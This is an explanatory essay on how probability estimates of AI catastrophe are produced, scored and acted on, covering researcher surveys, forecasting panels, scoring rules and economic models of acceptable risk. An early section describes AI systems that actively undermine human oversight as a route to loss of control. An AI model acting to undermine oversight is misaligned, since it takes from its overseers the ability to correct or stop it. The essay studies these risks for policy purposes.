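# Do calibrated estimates of AI catastrophe make decision-makers careful or fatalistic?

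## What calibration, caution and fatalism mean

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of a large share of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have estimated its probability, and many people assume that decision-makers would be more careful if they knew the right figure. What will a minister or the head of an AI laboratory do if they think the chance is 1% and a trusted adviser then makes a convincing case for 10%?

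A higher estimate of the risk does not by itself determine how a decision-maker responds. A minister who comes to believe the 10% estimate is usually expected to slow something down, pay for more safety work or seek an agreement with rivals. Governments have relied on a version of this expectation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, explains that governments started the series because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. But the minister could also do nothing, or could conclude that nobody can prevent the disaster and that the country may as well enjoy the benefits first.

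### What counts as a catastrophe, and who decides

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve either loss of control or misuse. In the misuse accounts, a person who wants to do mass harm gets help from an AI system, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on computer systems that a society depends on. Most misuse, such as an AI-written scam, falls far short of catastrophe, but an engineered pandemic might kill a large share of humanity.

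Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this requires systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. They focus on systems that actively undermine oversight and treat separately the "passive" case, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both cases as loss of control. Two forecasters who agree about every fact could therefore give different estimates, and the one using the wider definition must give an estimate at least as high.

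A person's single estimate of the probability of doom is informally called p(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, but the exact scenarios vary by speaker and there is no standard way to calculate the number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put a 10–25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That statement includes no date, death toll or assumption about what governments will do in the meantime. A minister who moves from 1% to 10% after hearing such a figure may also have changed what the estimate covers.

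Three groups of people can act on an estimate. Laboratory leaders choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, and have had much freedom in doing so. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. But Bengio and colleagues say that most such measures are voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some of them law.

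Governments can bind every laboratory on their territory and negotiate with other governments. They face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The public controls no laboratory and writes no law, but it presses laboratories and governments by voting, buying, protesting and complaining, as it could in the public debate of September 2026 over the pace of AI development. A laboratory head who hears a 10% estimate can delay a model tomorrow, but most citizens who hear the same estimate can do little beyond asking someone else to act.

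### Probability and calibration

A 10% chance of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what they know. Nobody can work it out by counting past catastrophes, as an insurer does with house fires. One way to define it is to imagine a choice between two bets with the same prize. The person wins the first if the event happens, and the second if they draw a red ball from an urn where 10 of the 100 balls are red. If they have no preference between the bets, their degree of belief is 10%. When the adviser moves the minister from 1% to 10%, only the minister's confidence changes.

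Calibration is one measure of the quality of degrees of belief. It is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Suppose an analyst picks ten unrelated events, such as the failure of a particular bank or the collapse of a particular ceasefire, and gives each a 10% chance of happening within the year. If the analyst is well calibrated, about one of the ten will happen.

It takes far more than ten forecasts to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from a slightly overconfident one. If each of ten events has exactly a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none happens, a 39% chance that exactly one does and a 26% chance that two or more do. But five or more would happen in only about one in 600 such sets, so an analyst who saw five happen would have good reason to think the estimates too low.

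Perfectly calibrated forecasters can also disagree. Suppose that ten of 100 events eventually happen. One forecaster gives every event a 10% chance and is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who knows more, gives 2% to fifty of the events, of which one happens, and 18% to the other fifty, of which nine happen. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated too, yet a minister who asked both about any one event would hear estimates that differ by a factor of either five or nearly two. The second forecaster is more useful because the estimates separate the likelier events from the less likely ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

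This makes the phrase "the true risk of AI catastrophe" hard to interpret. An extinction happens at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. Ten years without one would be the more likely outcome whether the right figure for the decade was 1% or 10%. A "calibrated estimate" of AI catastrophe can therefore only mean an estimate from a person or method whose other probabilities have matched outcomes. A further argument is needed to show that skill at forecasting questions about banks and ceasefires carries over to an unprecedented event.

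### Caution, alarm and fatalism

Caution means giving something up, such as time, money or a competitive advantage, to lower a risk. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards take work to build and may make a product less useful, so adding them is a form of caution, though a milder one than holding a model back.

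People easily mistake alarm for caution, but decision-makers are cautious only if they give something up because of a risk. Believing that a catastrophe is possible, or dreading it, is not enough. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) describes one approach that treats perceived risk as a judgement about how likely and how bad an event is, and another that treats it as a feeling of being in danger. A person can have the feeling without the judgement, as when someone walking down a dark, empty street feels at risk while knowing that the street is safe. A minister can likewise stay calm while believing that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, or dread one that they think has a 1% chance.

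In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published the best-known public warning about AI, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Signing did not commit any of them to delay a model or spend money. The statement is good evidence that they wanted the world to take the danger seriously, but showing that they were cautious would require evidence of what they were willing to lose.

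Fatalism is the belief that one's own action will not change the outcome. Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, built a scale of 16 statements to measure it, and people rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Seven statements express fatalism, for example "Since whatever will be will be, it doesn't really matter what I do". The other nine express the opposite, such as the belief that it is within one's power to help slow the spread, and the researchers reversed the scores on these before averaging. No statement is about how many people the virus will kill, so someone who expected millions of deaths could still have a very low fatalism score.

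The nine reversed statements describe efficacy, which requires believing both that an available action would work and that one is able to take it. A citizen may be sure that an international treaty would reduce the danger from AI but equally sure that they have no influence over whether states sign one. The head of a laboratory can postpone a release but may doubt that doing so would make anyone safer. Fatalism is a belief about one's own influence, and since some people have very little, either of them may be right.

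Pessimism, the belief that the outcome will probably be bad, is easy to confuse with fatalism because both sound gloomy. One minister might put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and think that a strict law would reduce it to 40%, while another puts it at 10% and thinks that no law would change it. The first is a pessimist with a strong reason to act, while the second is fairly hopeful but, as a fatalist, has no reason to act. The case for caution depends on how much people think action would lower the risk, so a higher estimate can weaken that case if it also persuades them that the reduction would be smaller.

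In *Pessimism*, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends the gloomier outlook along similar lines. By pessimism she means taking suffering seriously and refusing to assume progress, which is broader than predicting that things will end badly. She objects to the linguist Noam Chomsky's choice between being optimistic and giving up, and points to Albert Camus, a central figure in the pessimist tradition and one of the most politically committed philosophers. She grants that people convinced that things will get worse whatever they do may end up doing nothing, but adds that those convinced that things will turn out fine whatever they do have no more reason to act. In both cases, the harm comes from believing that one's actions make no difference. Her later book about climate change and ecological loss, *Hopeful Pessimism*, argues that the thing to avoid is fatalism or self-serving resignation.

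Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the lazy argument. If fate has already decided whether a patient will recover, there is no point in calling a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that fate may have decided both that someone calls the doctor and that the patient recovers as a result. A listener who takes "10%" as a fixed fact about the future makes a similar mistake. Whoever produced the figure had to guess what ministers and laboratories would do, and that guess may have included the listener's own choice.

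### From an estimate to an action

The study of emergency warnings has the most practical account of how information about danger turns into behaviour. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies of floods, hurricanes, chemical spills and similar events for the United States government. In their account a person hears a warning, gives it a meaning, decides whether to believe it, asks whether it applies personally, and then chooses what to do, while looking for confirmation all along. People do not always take these stages in the same order, and some skip a stage. For a decision-maker with a probability of AI catastrophe, the sequence comes down to five steps:

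1. The person hears the estimate.
2. The person believes it.
3. The person works out what it implies.
4. The person thinks that some available action would help.
5. The person can afford to take that action.

Mileti and Sorensen warn that people miss messages through habit, or because they hear only what they want to hear. In a government, a figure may also pass through several layers of staff before it reaches the minister, and "10%, on this definition, by this date" can become "some experts are worried".

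People who receive a warning look for confirmation before they believe it. A family with a flood warning phones the neighbours, and a minister with an alarming estimate phones a second expert. That expert may well disagree, since Bengio and colleagues find that some people think loss of control is implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The minister could then go back to an estimate of 1%.

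People who accept the same estimate can still interpret it in opposite ways. Mileti and Sorensen note that some people may take a 50% probability to mean that an event is certain, and others that it is unlikely. If the estimated chance of AI catastrophe is 10%, one minister may focus on the one-in-ten chance of losing everything, while another may conclude that things will probably be fine.

Whether a decision-maker acts on an estimate depends on much more than the size of the danger. In the Protective Action Decision Model, a standard account of how people respond to hazards, warnings shape how people perceive the threat, the possible protective actions, and the other people and organisations involved. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* describes these three perceptions as jointly guiding whether people begin a recommended action and whether they carry it out properly.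 Raising a minister's estimate of AI catastrophe from 1% to 10% changes only the perception of the threat. A good hurricane warning names a place, a time and a road inland, but a bare probability of AI catastrophe leaves the minister to find out what would help and who else would have to cooperate.

Officials often hold back because of the consequences of acting. According to Mileti and Sorensen, officials deciding whether to warn the public weigh the expense, their legal liability, their reputation, whether people could reach safety in time, and what others expect of them. When a tsunami seemed possible in 1965, officials in Crescent City, California, feared that the public would punish them for ordering another evacuation if no wave came. Around the volcano Mount St. Helens, the authorities moved the evacuation boundaries partly to split the cost of roadblocks between two counties and to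 keep businesses accessible. A minister who delays AI development risks the embarrassment of a false alarm on a larger scale, because if no catastrophe happens, people will find it hard to tell whether the delay prevented one or was never needed.

Even a person who decides to respond may not respond with caution. *What drives people's protective behaviors* summarises the Protective Action Decision Model, in which circumstances help or hinder the decision, and the person may then take protective action, search for more information, or try to manage their own distress. A decision-maker who commissions another review is searching for information, and one who refuses to read the next review is managing distress.

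Caution normally requires all five steps, so if each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in three. Steps can fail through inattention or lack of money, but three responses can keep an accurate estimate from leading to caution even in someone who has listened carefully. Fatalism means accepting the 10% estimate and concluding that nothing one does will change it. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard or a reassuring estimate makes an activity seem safer. A developer who accepts the replacement argument decides that abstaining is pointless because someone else will build the technology anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, has given this belief as his reason for joining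 the race to superintelligence.

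## Producing an estimate of AI catastrophe and checking its calibration

An adviser who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% could have taken the figure from a survey of AI researchers, a panel of practised forecasters, a model that multiplies several smaller probabilities, or a set of AI forecasting systems. People using these methods have published medians from below 1% to above 10%. The medians differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because the questions covered different events.

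### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers since 2016, and its series is the largest and longest-running of its kind. The project collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

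The team asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question did not specify a time frame. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had been 5% a year earlier, but opinion may have moved less than this doubling suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that 38% to 51% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

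Wording can change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but they gave 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. The answers about extinction varied less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question in 2023 produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 round also produced a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction.

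It is harder to know whether the people who replied resemble those who did not. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, but comparing response rates cannot show how worried the researchers who did not reply were. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event.

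The 2024 answers are also old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred a slower pace and 34% a faster one, though the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

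### Tournaments and panels of forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, reports that 169 forecasters worked through four stages between June and October. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They tried to persuade one another and were offered money for doing so.

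In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and also point to the spread within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds. The institute then brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed, a project it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in worldview, so further argument about AI may not close the gap.

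The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave of May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause one at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The figure for 2100 rose to 10% on the assumption of rapid AI progress.

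Small differences in how a panel phrases a question can mislead people who read only the results. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement for the panel, corrects the institute's account of one answer. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. It first misreported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

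Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, both far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030.

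### Step-by-step models and forecasts by AI systems

An analyst can also estimate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Suppose the analyst gives an 80% chance that somebody this century builds AI capable of overpowering humanity, a 30% chance that such a system would then resist human control, and a 20% chance that nobody would stop it in time. The product is 4.8%. The analyst has to estimate each later probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and the product leaves out any other route to catastrophe, such as misuse.

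A model like this lets a critic object to one step instead of the whole figure, but small errors in the steps multiply. If the analyst raised the probability of one step from 30% to 45% and another from 20% to 30%, the estimate would rise from 4.8% to 10.8%.

Measurements can support some steps in an estimate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 biology and biosecurity experts on human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Researchers can test whether an AI system has met that part of the condition for the higher estimate, but both estimates still rest on judgement.

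AI systems have recently begun to make these forecasts too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short rationale, and the institute repeats the process weekly. In September 2026 the models put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

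These forecasts don't count as an independent second opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models gave about 10%, the same as the median researcher. Kauk warns that they probably repeat their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. The four models in the Outlook can also find such surveys online, so a minister who checks the researchers' answer against a model's may gain no new evidence.

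| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | None | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-caused death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
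| Four AI models, 2026 | AI-caused death of at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |

### How to score a forecast

Scoring rules compare a forecast's probability with the outcome once it is known. The Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the probability. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens.

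Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.090 by saying 10%, but a worse score of about 0.098 by saying 1%. Forecasters also score better if they can tell likelier events from less likely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. Of the two perfectly calibrated forecasters described earlier, the one who gave every event 10% would average 0.090, while the one who made that distinction would average about 0.084.

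The outcome of a single event reveals little about a forecaster's calibration. If one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance this decade, another gives it 10%, and no catastrophe occurs, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second gets 0.01. The 1% estimate scores better, but it would also do so nine times in ten if the true chance were exactly 10%.

If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 10%, a safe decade favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who trusted both equally at the start would now favour the first by 52 to 48. If the two had disagreed in the same way about 32 unrelated events, and none had happened, the evidence would favour the lower estimates by about 21 to 1, but extinction offers no such series of events to check forecasts against.

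Forecasters can be scored without waiting for the outcome if they are rewarded for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The 2022 tournament used it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they point out that later forecasters now have an obvious number to copy, the published median, so future panels could agree more closely without having learned anything.

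### What experts and superforecasters have got right and wrong

Forecasters can build a track record on questions whose outcomes become known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it takes questions from prediction markets and public databases before anyone knows the outcomes. Superforecasters long had the best scores, and the institute reports that an AI model matched them in July 2026. This is good evidence that superforecasters and the model can estimate ordinary probabilities well, though most of these questions resolve far sooner than a forecast for 2100.

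Forecasts of smaller AI disasters offer a more direct check. Harford, a columnist for the *Financial Times*, notes that the Outlook also covers losses as small as a thousand lives, which people can observe and may learn from when judging larger risks. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The record of such events over the years would show whose estimates were too high or too low, but not how often a small disaster grows into one that kills a tenth of humanity.

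Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked sooner. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The official 2026 total will give an early indication of whether the experts' forecasts are roughly the right size.

The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on conversations with the institute's staff. One failure the post lists is their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year.

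If an event given a 5% chance happens, that proves little about the forecaster's calibration, since about one in twenty such events should happen. Some experts who spoke to the blog's author argued that even a long list of misses may amount to one mistake, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspected a more basic problem with how superforecasters work, which is usually to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. This may work badly in a field that is changing quickly.

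Superforecasters may already have adjusted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The same survey asked what length of task AI could complete with this reliability by the end of 2026. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters forecast 3.5, so both groups' forecasts can soon be checked against the same result.

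If the experts keep underestimating how fast AI will progress, their estimates of catastrophe will be too low by their own reasoning, because they thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. But an expert who is right about the speed of AI progress could still be wrong about how dangerous rapid progress is.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

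Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that a reasonable sceptic could accept, and a probability alone is not one. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify the probability and reject all three.

The forecaster could base the estimate on past cases, as a car insurer does with the records of similar drivers. Proposed comparisons for AI catastrophe include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that neither is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

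Forecasters have no theory of technological progress and government comparable to the one astronomers use for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can work out from these how often larger ones should occur and how large an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to rely on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the superforecasters.

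Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past success in one field does not justify trusting a forecaster in a very different one. Someone who predicts elections well, for example, has not earned belief in a prediction about aliens. They add that scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using the logarithmic score, that the other forecaster is better.

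They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They write that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety.

The claim about rare events is weaker than it looks, because the figure of a hundred million depends on how the comparison was set up. Few of the imagined events are rare, and the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. A judge could ask directly about rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, the judge would have good reason to think the estimates were too high, because correct 1% estimates would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A judge can therefore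 detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks, but needs hundreds of suitable questions to do so.

A forecaster can reasonably give weight to the upper end of a range. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should state about 5%, because they should bet on that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a figure closer to the middle of the forecaster's range, but a bettor who ignored the possibility of 10% would lose money on average.

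Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader of their essay objected, asking how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer critics who say that forecasts may be too low by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI companies should have to prove their products safe will put the burden on the companies.

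Their point about aliens is much harder to answer, because forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on an unprecedented event. A minister can reasonably treat these estimates as evidence that informed people do not consider the danger negligible, but has little basis for choosing between 3% and 5%. Even Narayanan and Kapoor do not want forecasters to stop publishing. They ask for a clear account of the method and evidence behind each figure. An adviser can supply that account, along with the definition of catastrophe, the deadline and the range of estimates.

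### A better estimate could be higher or lower

Some decision-makers would learn that the true risk is lower than they think, although people who want them to know it often assume it is higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If the 2022 superforecasters were right, all three should lower their estimates a great deal.

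If a perfect method produced an estimate of 10% for the AI Impacts question, the 49% of researchers who gave less than 10% would have to raise their estimates, and the 26% who gave 25% or more would have to cut theirs by more than half. If it produced an estimate of 2%, most of the researchers would have to lower theirs.

A person's estimate also doesn't show how alarmed they are. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which is higher than every median in the table above. If she accepted the expert panel's 5%, she would be better informed by that panel's standard and have less reason to worry. To predict whether a new estimate will alarm or reassure a minister, an adviser first needs to know what figure the minister already has in mind.

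## Working out what a probability justifies

A minister who accepts a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe still has to decide whether that risk is too high. That depends on what successful AI would be worth, how good life would be without it, and whether waiting would lower the risk. Two ministers who accept the same calibrated estimate could answer these questions differently and make opposite decisions without either reasoning badly.

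### The highest risk worth accepting

Economists usually compare risky choices by expected utility: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let W be the value of the future if nobody builds the technology, let S be its value if somebody builds it and all goes well, and let a catastrophe have a value of zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × S. It is the better choice when

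(1 − p) × S > W, which means p < 1 − W/S.

The highest risk worth accepting is therefore 1 − W/S. If success would make the future twice as valuable, this threshold is 50%, so a 10% risk is worth taking. If success would make it only 5% more valuable, the threshold is about 4.8%, so a 10% risk is too high.

A government can also build the technology later. Suppose a delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, but would lose some of the value of success, S, because people would die or stay poor in the meantime. Going ahead now is worth 0.90 × S, and waiting is worth 0.95 × S minus whatever the delay loses. Waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than about 5% of S. If the risk would still be 10% after the delay, any loss makes waiting worse.

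### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) puts numbers on this comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines an AI technology that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone when people start using it. He finds that the highest risk worth accepting depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

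Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a person. When γ is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. If a year of life today counts as 6 and γ is 2, no amount of wealth can raise the value of a year above 7.

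Jones calculates the threshold by adding up all future years, with later years counting for less. On the same scale, the total is 325 without the AI and about 342 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and a case in which AI halves the yearly death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

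| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth barely raises the threshold when γ is 2 or 3, because people already have nearly all the utility that consumption can give them. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. A minister who expects AI to produce cheap goods should therefore accept much less risk than one who expects it to cure heart disease and cancer, even if both believe the same estimate.

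In a simpler version of the model, the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. With log utility and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. At a 2% yearly risk, the best choice is not to use it at all. Jones says he made up both rates for illustration, but the example shows that a small correction to an estimate can reverse a decision.

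Jones assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the thresholds. He also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to allow for pauses. In 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

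### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Most governments will face smaller choices than whether to allow AI at all, such as how much to spend on making it safer. To make these choices, they can use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

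American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies this by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of output. He concludes that spending 5% of output a year could be justified if it were effective enough, and that spending at least 1% is justified in most of the cases he models, even when he gives no weight to future generations. In an article for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give an exact figure.

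The $100,000 is the value per person of removing the whole 1% risk. A safety programme that would remove only half of it is worth $50,000 per person. If the minister's estimate rises from 1% to 10% but the programme would still remove only half a percentage point, it is worth no more than before. If it would remove half of the larger risk, the same arithmetic gives $500,000 per person, which most people could not pay. At that point, a value that economists derive from small risks is no longer a useful guide.

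Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, that risk would have justified spending $30,000 per person, but 4% of output was less than $4,000 per person. The pandemic shows that a country will make large sacrifices over a risk of this size. They may have fallen far short of what the formula allows partly because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose.

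### People now alive and people not yet born

In most of these calculations, waiting looks like the safe option. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees, because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might prevent most such deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive.

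People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

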